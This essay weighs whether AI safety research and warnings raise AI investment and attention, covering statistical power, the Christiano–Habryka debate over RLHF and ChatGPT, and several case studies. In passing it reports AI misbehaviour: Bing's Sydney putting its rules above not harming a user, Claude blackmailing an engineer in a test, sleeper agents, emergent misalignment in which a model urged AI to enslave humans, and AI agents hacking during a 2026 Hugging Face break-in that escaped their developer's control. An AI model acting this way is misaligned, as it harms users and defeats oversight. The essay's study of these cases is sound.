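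The study examined policy, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants, and compared the dispute with similar ones among environmentalists. It found little sign that present harms had lost attention or funding. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, privacy and lost jobs. Critics who focus on present harms gained Twitter followers at least as quickly as before. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. However, three of the four roundtables on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 concerned existential risk.

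The study analyzed the search data with a statistical model that adjusted for general interest in AI. When interest in existential risk was one standard deviation higher, interest in copyright was 0.3 standard deviations lower and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League was 0.3 higher. Most of the other estimates were too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

The writer called each kind of evidence weak and acknowledged that the statistical model was inaccurate, since it probably left out other influences. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so grants from August 2023 may reflect decisions made before the spring. Five prominent events also occurred within eleven weeks, so nobody could use this data to isolate the open letter's effect.

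The model is even less suited to testing whether safety warnings draw attention to AI, because it assumes that general interest in AI affects interest in existential risk but not the reverse. That assumption may be acceptable in a study of whether one concern displaces another, but it rules out the effect that a reviewer worried about attention wants to measure.

### How large an effect would have to be

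Suppose a reviewer has monthly totals for AI investment, with 24 months before a safety paper and 6 months after it. As an illustration, assume that the totals have no trend and vary independently around their average by 20 per cent (one standard deviation). The standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

20% × √(1/24 + 1/6) ≈ 9%

She wants to call a change significant only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time. That requires a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 18 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing that threshold (80 per cent "power"), the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

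(1.96 + 0.84) × 9.1% ≈ 26%

Private investment in AI averaged about $29 billion a month in 2025. At that level, the test would be reasonably likely to detect a paper's effect only if the paper attracted about $44 billion or more in six months. A paper that attracted $1 billion would produce a statistically significant result about 5 per cent of the time, the same rate as a paper with no effect.

Monthly totals probably vary by much more than the assumed 20 per cent, because a few very large deals can dominate them. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* cites an estimate that such deals make up about 73 per cent of the value of global AI investment, and OpenAI's $40 billion round alone was larger than an average month's total. If the variation is 40 per cent, the smallest detectable effect doubles to about 51 per cent.

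Investment also has a strong trend. If it doubles every year, the average for the six months after any date will be about 2.2 times the average for the 24 months before, whether or not anyone published a safety paper. The reviewer has to remove that trend first, and any mistake in doing so adds to the error.

Using ten years of monthly data from before the paper instead of two would lower the smallest detectable effect only from 26 to 23 per cent, because she would still have just six months of data from after it. To detect a 5 per cent effect, she would need about 21 years of data from before the paper and another 21 from after it.

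She therefore learns very little from a result that isn't significant. Suppose she thinks beforehand that a paper is equally likely to have raised investment by 5 per cent or not at all. The test will give a non-significant result 95 per cent of the time if there is no effect, and about 91.5 per cent of the time if there is a 5 per cent effect. After such a result, she should raise her probability of no effect from 50 per cent to 51 per cent. If the alternative had been a 26 per cent effect, she should have raised it to about 83 per cent. The test can give her a fairly good reason to doubt an effect that large, but one estimate of ChatGPT's effect on AI investment is only 2–5 per cent.

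A significant result can also mislead the reviewer. If the true effect is a 5 per cent increase, the estimate will be significant only if chance raises it to 18 per cent or more, so she would report an effect more than three times the true size.

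## A worked estimate: human-feedback training and ChatGPT

The estimate that ChatGPT raised AI investment by 2–5 per cent comes from an argument between Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka in early 2023. Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), defended that work in January in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

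Neither had data on what investors would have done without ChatGPT, so all their figures are guesses. But both explained how they made those guesses, so readers can see where they disagreed.

Strictly speaking, any money that RLHF brought in this way came through the technical route, because OpenAI used the method to build a product. Few 2023 investors can have been reacting to a safety paper.

### What RLHF adds to a language model

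A language model first learns to predict text, mostly from the internet. At this stage it may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common online. Developers then usually train it in three more steps:

1. People write good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's 40 labellers wrote about 13,000 examples.
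2. People compare several of the model's answers to the same question. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer.
3. The developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for straying too far from the version they had after step 1.

RLHF usually means steps 2 and 3. The reward model turns scores into predictions about people's choices:

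Probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

Much of the argument is about how much steps 2 and 3 add to a good version of step 1.

### From the 2017 paper to ChatGPT

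Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full time in 2017. He considered having a computer program supply the feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. In a 2017 paper with DeepMind's safety team, they described an algorithm that learned what people wanted by having them choose between two attempts at a task. They tested it on games and simulated robots, not conversation.

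That year Christiano also tried the method on a language model, with help from his colleague Alec Radford, but the results did not look good enough to pursue. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Ryan Lowe then led the work of applying it. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT.

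A different group built the chatbot. Kara Manke, who interviewed John Schulman for UC Berkeley, says that he led the reinforcement learning team that developed it. Schulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that his team had earlier worked on a system that answered questions by browsing the web, and had noticed that people always want to ask a follow-up question. They built a chat assistant on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had finished training at the beginning of 2022.

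| Link in the chain | What else it needed |
|---|---|
| From the 2017 paper to RLHF for language models | Better language models, a larger team and new software |
| From there to InstructGPT | GPT-3, paid labellers and people to turn research into a product |
| From there to ChatGPT | GPT-3.5, examples of dialogue, a chat interface and a decision to release it free |
| From ChatGPT to more investment | Millions of users, and executives and investors who reacted to them |

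Most of the second column did not come from safety research. A reply in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* points out that ordinary NLP researchers at Google invented the transformer, and that Radford's work on pre-training it had nothing to do with alignment.

Without the 2017 paper, the 2019 project would probably have come later, since Christiano was involved in both. It is much less clear that ChatGPT would have come later, because by 2022 OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to make its models easier to use.

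### Habryka's case for $10 billion

Habryka thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He estimated that together these effects brought about $10 billion of investment into AI capabilities, beyond what GPT-3 had already attracted. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF because he considered it the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

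He did not think another company would have done the same at about the same time. By his count, a year and a half passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without any other capabilities-focused laboratory setting up its own RLHF system. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

The gap was actually about two and a half years, but that doesn't help his argument much. GPT-3.5 did not exist for most of that time, and Schulman's team spent most of 2022 building the assistant on it. The delay may have been due more to the lack of a good enough underlying model than to nobody having thought of using RLHF.

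Habryka also overlooked DeepMind, which had announced its chatbot Sparrow two months before ChatGPT came out. *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) lists Sparrow alongside ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as an application of RLHF. But DeepMind had worked on the 2017 paper and later hired Irving, and Habryka wanted examples from organisations with no such connection to Christiano's work.

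His sharpest complaint was about inconsistency. For two years, he said, people had assured him that RLHF was not a bottleneck for commercial products, while also claiming that their work on it mattered because it might not happen otherwise. They could hardly escape blame for ChatGPT by arguing that others would have developed RLHF anyway if they had denied this when claiming credit for safety.

Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF, and that doing it early let safety researchers start sooner on the harder problems it leaves unsolved. He argued that OpenAI did the work before it mattered commercially, and that others would have done it by the time it did. These claims are consistent, since a two-year head start can help researchers without affecting a product that nobody is ready to build. But the argument holds only if commercial developers would have caught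 up by about late 2022. If they had needed until 2024, the head start would have sped up the product too.

Another commenter argued that if RLHF was replaceable, Christiano's work must have been neutral overall. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that speeding things up is the main effect of most research.

### Christiano's case for a smaller effect

Christiano began by expecting safety researchers' accidental contribution to capabilities to usually be a small part of the total, because they are a small fraction of the people working on AI and most of them are not trying to speed it up. He accepted that the details of a case could overturn this expectation.

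He thought the chat format and easy access mattered much more to ChatGPT's success than RLHF. People had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, and ChatGPT suddenly made the improvement obvious. In his view, OpenAI would have had much the same success if it had trained the model only to imitate good conversations.

His main evidence came from comparing two OpenAI models that developers could already use. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, and the comparisons he had seen suggested a real but modest improvement. One participant who used these models most days agreed, and said the big improvement had come earlier, between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Another had tried conversing with text-davinci-002, found the results unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT was much better on the day it came out.

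The comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of human feedback. The two models may have had different training data, and OpenAI may have improved the later one in other ways. More importantly, text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate answers that people had rated highly, including answers written by models. Some researchers count that as a form of RLHF. By their definition, both models used human feedback, so comparing them can't show what a chatbot would have been like without it.

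The evidence that the interface drew the attention is a little better. Developers had been able to use text-davinci-002 since March 2022, and it caused far less excitement than ChatGPT did that December. But the two models also differed in training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interface.

Christiano also argued that the gap between what models could do and what people believed they could do was bound to close, probably no later than the release of GPT-4. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. But OpenAI released it to the public through ChatGPT, so it is hard to know how much attention GPT-4 would have attracted by itself.

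Christiano thought Schulman would have built ChatGPT, or something equally good, without the earlier RLHF work. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety and that someone could have talked him out of it by convincing him that RLHF was removing a commercial obstacle. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

### Arguing over the total

Christiano then asked Habryka how much money there was to explain. Habryka worked through his figures as follows:

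| Quantity | Habryka's guess |
|---|---|
| All AI investment in 2023 | $200–500 billion |
| Variation from year to year, at 50 per cent | $100–250 billion |
| The half of that variation that depends on products | $50–125 billion |
| ChatGPT's $10 billion as a share of the product-dependent variation | 8–20 per cent |

He thought 8–20 per cent was about right for the biggest AI product in years, and said even 40 per cent would not seem crazy.

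A third participant thought the total was much too high. If four large companies each invested $50 billion, and each new employee cost $900,000 a year including equipment, each company would need about 55,000 more people, but their entire workforces were only 100,000–200,000. The participant guessed that the large companies would invest about $50 billion in total. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups gives $150 billion, and $10 billion is about 7 per cent of that.

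Stanford HAI's investment total for 2023, about $201 billion, leaves out companies' spending on their own research and data centres, so Habryka's range was reasonable. The total was much higher in 2021 than in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. Investment might have fallen further without ChatGPT, but an effect of a few per cent would be far too small to detect in the totals.

Christiano initially thought it unlikely that ChatGPT's reception had raised OpenAI's valuation by $10 billion, but Habryka's claim was about investment across the whole industry. Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka defined AI investment, he said he would probably be happy to agree that ChatGPT had increased it by $10 billion, or 2–5 per cent. Much of their argument over money was therefore a misunderstanding, but their agreement did not cover how much of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF.

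### From dollars to weeks

Christiano guessed that 2–5 per cent more investment would bring very powerful AI forward by 1–2 weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. Allowing for other effects, he estimated that releasing ChatGPT made a difference of 1–4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks.

A crude calculation shows where numbers of this size could come from. If progress were proportional to investment, 2–5 per cent more money for a year would produce 2–5 per cent of an extra year's progress, or about 1–2.6 weeks. Real progress probably rises less than investment, because companies can't immediately find enough good researchers and chips. But if the increase lasted ten years, the same calculation would give 10–26 weeks. How long the extra investment lasts can therefore matter as much as its size in the first year.

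Habryka's figure was higher partly because he thought companies would aim much of the extra money directly at very powerful AI, making it 3–5 times as harmful per dollar as ordinary AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's 1–2 weeks by that range gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka also expected the first increase in investment to lead to further increases, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies. He later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

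These figures are for the release of ChatGPT. In a footnote he added later, Christiano made a "wild guess" about his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought it had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent during those years and shortened timelines by perhaps a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

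| What is being judged | Estimate | Effect on timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT | Christiano's | 1–4 weeks |
| Release of ChatGPT | Habryka's | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's contribution to ChatGPT | Half of Habryka's figure | 4–8 weeks |
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models | Christiano's | A few days |

Neither man gave the figure in the third row, but it follows from Habryka's claims if RLHF's share of the delay equals its share of ChatGPT's impact. The last two rows should differ, because one is about a technique that many people developed and the other is about one person's work. Blaming Christiano for 8–16 weeks would mean holding him responsible for GPT-3.5, the chat interface and OpenAI's decision to release the product.

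### Do the credits have to add up?

Christiano had objected that people's estimates for different causes added up to far more than the variation in AI investment. He later corrected part of this objection, noting that effect sizes, unlike variances, do not add up to 100 per cent.

Suppose that 100 independent causes are each equally likely to raise or lower a year's investment by $10 billion. Adding their sizes gives $1,000 billion. In practice many of them cancel out, so investment usually varies by much less. For independent causes, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the total is the sum of their variances:

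Variance of the total = 100 × ($10 billion)² = ($100 billion)²

The standard deviation is $100 billion, so a hundred causes can each have a $10 billion effect even if investment is typically only about $100 billion above or below its expected level.

Habryka accepted the correction, and it makes his claim easier to believe. If the standard deviation of annual investment is $100–250 billion, and products account for half the variance, ChatGPT's $10 billion explains about 0.3–2 per cent of the product-related variance, compared with 8–20 per cent under his original method.

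But the causes of an AI boom are not independent. Google reacted to ChatGPT, and investors reacted to Google. If each pair of causes had a correlation of just 0.1, about 27 causes of $10 billion each would be enough to produce a standard deviation of $100 billion.

The gains and losses in a particular year also still have to add up to the net change. Suppose that 55 of the 100 causes raised investment by $10 billion each and 45 lowered it by the same amount. Investment would end $100 billion above its expected level, but someone who listed only the causes that raised it would credit them with $550 billion. Christiano's complaint is still a fair criticism of anyone who leaves out the causes that lowered investment.

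One commenter argued that credits can also exceed the total because marginal effects overlap when an effect depends on several causes together. Google, for example, might have invested less if either RLHF or leaders willing to respond to ChatGPT had been absent.

Habryka also separated causes at different stages of the chain. He was willing to credit better chips with a quarter of the product-related variation, but he did not subtract that from ChatGPT's share because chips had helped make ChatGPT possible. Instead, credit given to chips left less for RLHF, another ingredient of the same product. This is a sensible way to avoid dividing the same money among a product and its parts.

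### Sydney as a test

In February 2023, Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot that soon became notorious under its internal name, Sydney. According to the newsletter *AI #1*, the chatbot's response to a user who had published its instructions included the line "My rules are more important than not harming you".

Habryka thought Sydney showed what happened when a company used the next best thing to RLHF. He relied on a theory from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, that Microsoft had rushed out a version of GPT-4 with only supervised fine-tuning. If Gwern was right, Habryka argued, RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it could not. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix Sydney, and offered to bet that more supervised training alone would leave much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

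Microsoft confirmed in March that Bing used an early version of GPT-4. The evidence that this version had skipped RLHF was less direct. One Microsoft manager's account of the safety work mentioned fine-tuning and automated testing but not RLHF. In early March, another manager said that an update included "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", which fits Habryka's prediction but doesn't show how the original version was trained. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against launching without more training.

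Even if Gwern was right, Sydney differed from ChatGPT in several other ways:

| | ChatGPT at launch | Sydney at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | GPT-3.5 | An early version of GPT-4 |
| Training after the first stage | Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF | Probably supervised fine-tuning only |
| Live web search | No | Yes |
| Preparation | Most of a year | Apparently rushed in the final months |

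Any of these could have contributed. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, the forum post that collected many of the examples, blamed poor fine-tuning but suggested that such behaviour might be harder to remove from larger models. Web search let the chatbot find news stories about its own strange behaviour, which may have encouraged more of it. One participant in the RLHF discussion thought Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, neither of which had used RLHF, did not.

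Sydney does expose a weakness in Christiano's evidence, because two models can answer ordinary questions equally well and still differ greatly in how often they threaten someone. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about its worst answers than its average ones. One commenter guessed that RLHF's main advantage was avoiding bad answers. If so, text-davinci-002 and 003 could still look similar in normal use.

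But Habryka went too far in calling Sydney economically unviable. Microsoft limited conversations, at first to five exchanges, and kept the product running. Sydney also attracted enormous attention, which is some evidence against the claim that RLHF caused most of the excitement about chatbots. Some of that attention was due to ChatGPT, so we can't tell how a badly behaved chatbot would have done if it had come first.

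Without RLHF, Microsoft's Bing chatbot Sydney might not have existed, because developers would have put more work into alternatives to RLHF than Microsoft did in its hurry to beat Google.

### What ChatGPT's developers could have done instead

The 2024 interview with Patel provides better evidence on the alternatives. Patel asked Schulman whether anyone with access to OpenAI's fine-tuning service could have made ChatGPT. Schulman said they could have made something "decently close" with GPT-3.5, but not by training it once on answers written by people, because even very good human answers are hard for a model to imitate perfectly. Developers would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers and the model learned from the corrections. He thought this could have come "pretty close", but would have been "non-trivial".

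This supports the part of Christiano's position that a method without reinforcement learning could have produced a similar chatbot, and the part of Habryka's that it would have taken considerably more work. Schulman's alternative also relies on people correcting the model's answers, so it replaces the reinforcement learning more than the human feedback. Nobody had built the system he described, and he may have underestimated the difficulty, but few people were better placed to judge.

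Schulman also partly supported the argument about the interface. OpenAI had released another model trained with reinforcement learning shortly before ChatGPT, and he said that adding a chat interface to it would have produced something fairly close to ChatGPT, though worse at getting facts right and recognising its own limits. But he thought the chat format had also improved training, because labellers had a clear idea of how a helpful assistant should behave, whereas "complete this text helpfully" had confused them. Credit for the format therefore overlaps with credit for the training.

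RLHF and related methods seem to have become more important since ChatGPT's launch. Schulman said that GPT-4's rating in head-to-head comparisons had risen by about 100 points since its release, mostly because of post-training. That is enough to win about 64 per cent of comparisons with the original version. Better data and repeated rounds of feedback also contributed, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of RLHF alone. It fits Christiano's view that RLHF would matter more over time, when companies would also have had more reason to invent it themselves.

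TeamDay's summary of a later interview with John Schulman quotes him as saying that "with full hindsight" a few people could have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019. This suggests that not knowing what to try was a major obstacle. But hindsight includes knowing that RLHF works, so his remark doesn't show that ChatGPT would have arrived when it did without the research that established this.

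### Facts and rules

Several of the disagreements are about facts, even if nobody can now check them: how good a chatbot without RLHF would have been in late 2022, how soon another product would have had the same effect, and how much faster ChatGPT's $10 billion advanced powerful AI than other investment did. Schulman's account narrows the first disagreement but does little to resolve the others.

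Other disagreements would remain even if both men knew all the facts. Suppose that ChatGPT attracted $10 billion, and that a version without RLHF, released on the same day, would have attracted $7 billion. (The $7 billion is invented.) RLHF's marginal effect is $3 billion. Someone who divides the credit equally among GPT-3.5, RLHF, the chat interface and the free release would give it $2.5 billion. If the version without RLHF would have attracted only $1 billion, the marginal effect rises to $9 billion and the equal share stays at $2.5 billion. Evidence about alternatives to RLHF therefore matters a great deal under marginal attribution, and not at all under equal shares. (It would also change a Shapley value.)

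Habryka's estimate of "at least half" mixes the two approaches. He argued that RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which supports giving it a large share of the credit. He also argued that nobody else would have supplied it, which is a claim about its marginal effect. Christiano's answer about replaceability addresses only the second argument.

The estimate also depends on the period chosen. If Christiano was right about GPT-4, ChatGPT brought the excitement forward by up to 15 weeks. A reviewer could then attribute to ChatGPT most of the extra investment in the first quarter of 2023, but perhaps very little of the total by the end of 2025.

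## Deciding whether the attention helped or harmed

Habryka and Christiano disagreed about how much ChatGPT's success had sped up AI, but both saw faster progress as a downside. Attention can also bring benefits. The same news story may lead one reader to buy shares in an AI company, another to study AI safety and a third to draft a law.

The size of an attention effect doesn't determine whether it helped. Suppose a paper brings $50 million to AI developers and $10 million to safety research. (These numbers, like those in the illustrations below, are invented.) The paper does net good only if a dollar spent on safety does more than five times as much good as a dollar spent on development does harm.

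Knowing who reacted may not settle whether the attention helped or harmed, either. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes an account of a US House hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Representative Neal Dunn asked there about two safety papers. In one, Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer during a test. The other was about AI "sleeper agents" that could behave normally for months before activating. Anthropic's head of policy tried to reassure Dunn, who replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better". A lawmaker alarmed by the papers could decide that AI needs stricter rules, or that the United States must build it before China does.

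### Do warnings advertise AI's power?

A warning that an AI system could cause a disaster implies that the system can do something impressive. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that OpenAI's chief executive accused Anthropic of using fear to market Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in 2026. Altman runs a rival company, so he had his own reasons for saying this. But he may also be an example of the effect, since Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* claims that "doomer" writing about AI inspired him to found OpenAI.

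Investors now have much better evidence of AI's power than safety warnings. When OpenAI started in 2015, an essay about superintelligence could introduce a reader to the whole idea. After the investment boom of 2025, few investors can still be learning from safety papers that AI might be important. A warning about a model that outsiders can't use is a partial exception, because outsiders have to rely mostly on the developer's claims.

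The advertising argument also depends on what the warning is about. A model that breaks into well-defended computers looks powerful, so an investor is more likely to see a business opportunity in it than in a model that looks unreliable because it gives absurd and dangerous advice.

### Do they build support for caution?

Defenders of publicity argue that voters and officials won't restrict a technology unless they think it's dangerous. The House hearing offers some support for this. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi opposed the release of any American or Chinese AI "until we know it's safe". He was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) to follow human values and the laws that apply to humans.

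A lawmaker's plan may not become law, though, and public concern can take forms that safety researchers would never choose. In April 2026, *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise—and it’s starting to turn violent* (Nolan, 2026) described a growing backlash. Transformer suggests that one attack may have been a foreseeable result of technical experts raising the alarm before they had built a broad political coalition. It adds that protests with hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else does, can attract only so many people. If that is right, warnings without political organisation behind them may cause a lot of fear without leading to much policy.

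Reassuring results raise the opposite worry. Critics of safety research inside AI companies argue that it makes the companies look safer than they are, which weakens support for limits on AI development. A widely reported success could then do more harm than a widely reported failure. But people who worry less because a system really is safer haven't made a mistake, so the strength of the criticism depends on how much the publicity overstates the progress.

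### Is it better to get the attention early?

If, as Christiano thought, people were bound to notice how much AI could do, keeping quiet about it may only mean that investors react later and all at once. Suppose annual investment starts at $100 billion:

| Investment ($bn) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total | Largest rise in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early attention | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 600 | 20 |
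| Late attention | 100 | 100 | 100 | 180 | 480 | 80 |

Early attention cuts the largest rise to a quarter of its size, which gives regulators and safety researchers more time to adapt. It also adds $120 billion of investment over the four years, and some of that money would bring powerful systems sooner. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends partly on what safety researchers could have done with three quiet years. Those years would have been worth less if most useful safety work requires studying advanced models.

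The table also assumes that both paths end at $180 billion, which is the most doubtful part of the argument because attention tends to lead to more attention. If the early path instead reached $220 billion in the fourth year, its largest rise would be $60 billion, and most of the smoothing would be gone.

### Emergent misalignment, 2025

A reaction is easiest to connect to a result when the people who reacted say what prompted them. Many did so after Jan Betley and his colleagues posted a paper in February 2025. They had trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws that no label or comment pointed out. The later version in *Nature*, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), reports that the model then gave misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions 20 per cent of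 the time. Some answers praised Nazi ideology, and others recommended that AI enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never answered this way. Models trained on secure code didn't behave similarly, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user explicitly asked for it. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

Fortune (2025) covered the paper on 4 March, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) followed on 13 August. *Nature* published the paper in January 2026 with a press release, which appears in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

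The best-documented effect was on safety research. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (June 2025) credited the paper with having "inspired substantial concurrent research effort" in interpretability. OpenAI's team, which built on the paper, found a pattern of activity inside the model that controlled how often it gave misaligned answers. The team also reduced that rate to zero by training the misaligned model on just 120 examples of secure code. In 2026, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues were still investigating why emergent misalignment varies so much from question to question (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*).

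Some of this work might have happened without the paper. Companies often train models on narrow tasks, and they would want to fix a fault that makes a product hostile to its users. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* mentions a survey in which experts failed to predict the result, so other teams probably weren't about to look for it. But Betley told Quanta Magazine that his team had found it by accident, and another team could have done the same.

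There is much less evidence that the finding affected policy. ARI, an American policy group, listed it among the most noteworthy safety research of 2025, so it at least reached people who try to influence lawmakers. Its effect on investment is unknown, but a chatbot that writes bad code and praises Nazis seems unlikely to attract investors.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos is a better test of the advertising argument. The company launched the model in early April 2026 but did not release it broadly. Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026) attributes the limited release to concern that the model could expose previously unknown security flaws.

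Officials reacted within days. On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about the risks. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that many of the executives were already in Washington. It relied on unnamed sources, but Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal (2026). On 15 April, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell warned in a memo, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), that the model's abilities posed risks for all companies.

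The meeting was clearly about Mythos, but the effect of the announcement is harder to separate from that of the model. The announcement looks helpful compared with Anthropic releasing the model to everyone without a warning, which would have given the banks less time to prepare. It looks much less helpful compared with Anthropic never building the model, which would have left the banks with one less threat to prepare for. Altman's accusation doesn't settle whether the announcement helped, because a warning can be sincere and useful to banks while also being good marketing.

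The evidence on competition and investment is weaker. By 16 April, Nolan had reported that OpenAI had launched a highly capable cybersecurity model. OpenAI can't have built it in little more than a week, but it may have hurried the launch because of Mythos. It may also have already planned to launch on that date, and we can't tell which from the timing. Similarly, an investor who bought into Anthropic that spring might have done so even if there had been no warning, because the company had a powerful new model.

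### The Hugging Face reports, August 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face had been public for almost six weeks when OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, published reports on it on 26 August. A reviewer judging the reports has to leave out anything people did before that date.

Publication of the reports can't have caused the many reactions that came before it. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* had already collected reactions from around the internet by the end of July, including those of an OpenAI researcher who seemed "spooked". Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. Publication can't have caused that pause either, but OpenAI's staff would have known some of the findings before the public did, so the investigation behind the reports might have contributed to it.

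After publication, the newsletter Interconnects argued that AI companies don't watch their models closely enough. It pointed out that the misbehaviour had developed over months and that OpenAI sometimes didn't learn of the hacks for weeks. This criticism depends on what OpenAI disclosed.

Government reactions are harder to attribute. In September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the break-in. He might have done so without the reports. According to Axios, a Federal Trade Commission investigation of AI companies had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident, but it could easily be mistaken for another reaction because news of it also came out that month.

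The reports gave investors evidence that AI agents could do difficult tasks and that a leading company had failed to control them, so investors could reasonably have become more or less enthusiastic.

The table rates how well public evidence connects each kind of reaction to the result.

| Result | Coverage | Policy | Safety or security work | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment paper | Strong | Weak | Strong | Unknown |
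| Mythos announcement | Strong | Strong for the model, less so for the announcement | Moderate | Timing only |
| Hugging Face reports | Strong | Strong for the incident, weak for the reports | Moderate | Unknown |

The investment column has the weakest evidence in every case. Researchers cite the papers they build on and officials explain why they called a meeting, but investors seldom publish their reasons. A reviewer who counts only documented reactions will therefore tend to find benefits and miss harms, whichever is larger.

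### How many capabilities researchers is one safety researcher worth?

Even with perfect records, a reviewer would have to weigh a new safety researcher against a new engineer at an AI company. MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, has suggested a rate for doing so. (One of the emergent misalignment researchers did the work as a MATS fellow, and the programme lists *Emergent Misalignment* among its research.)

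Critics had complained that such programmes add to AI hype and train people who end up working on capabilities. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, replied that one more median MATS scholar working on safety was worth 5–10 more median capabilities researchers. He gave two reasons: most capabilities researchers do "pointless stuff like image generation", and safety has more easy problems left to solve. The rate leads to a simple formula, with the result measured in median capabilities researchers:

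Net value = (rate × extra safety researchers) − extra capabilities researchers

Kidd thought it very unlikely that a MATS cohort produced even 1–5 capabilities researchers. If one safety researcher offsets five capabilities researchers, a cohort that did produce five would need to produce only one extra safety researcher to make up for them.

Only extra researchers count, in both capabilities and safety. Kidd believed that most scholars would have worked in AI anyway, since the median scholar was a graduate student in machine learning or a related subject. That reduces the number of capabilities researchers MATS can have added. But a scholar who would have gone into safety anyway isn't an extra safety researcher, although the training may make her a better one. If she would otherwise have worked on capabilities, moving her adds one safety researcher and removes one capabilities researcher,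 which is worth the rate plus one.

Publicity can attract a very different mix of people than MATS did. MATS advertised mainly through safety groups and job boards, paid much less than an industry internship, and required applicants to engage with difficult safety questions, while readers of a newspaper article go through no similar selection.

| Invented case | Extra safety researchers | Extra capabilities researchers | Net value at a rate of 1 | At a rate of 5 | At a rate of 10 | Break-even rate |
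|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective training programme | 20 | 5 | +15 | +95 | +195 | 0.25 |
| Well-publicised demonstration | 10 | 70 | −60 | −20 | +30 | 7 |
| Viral demonstration | 10 | 200 | −190 | −150 | −100 | 20 |

At all three rates, the training programme does net good and the viral demonstration does net harm. The well-publicised demonstration changes from harmful to helpful within Kidd's range of 5–10, so a reviewer who accepts that range still can't tell whether it helped.

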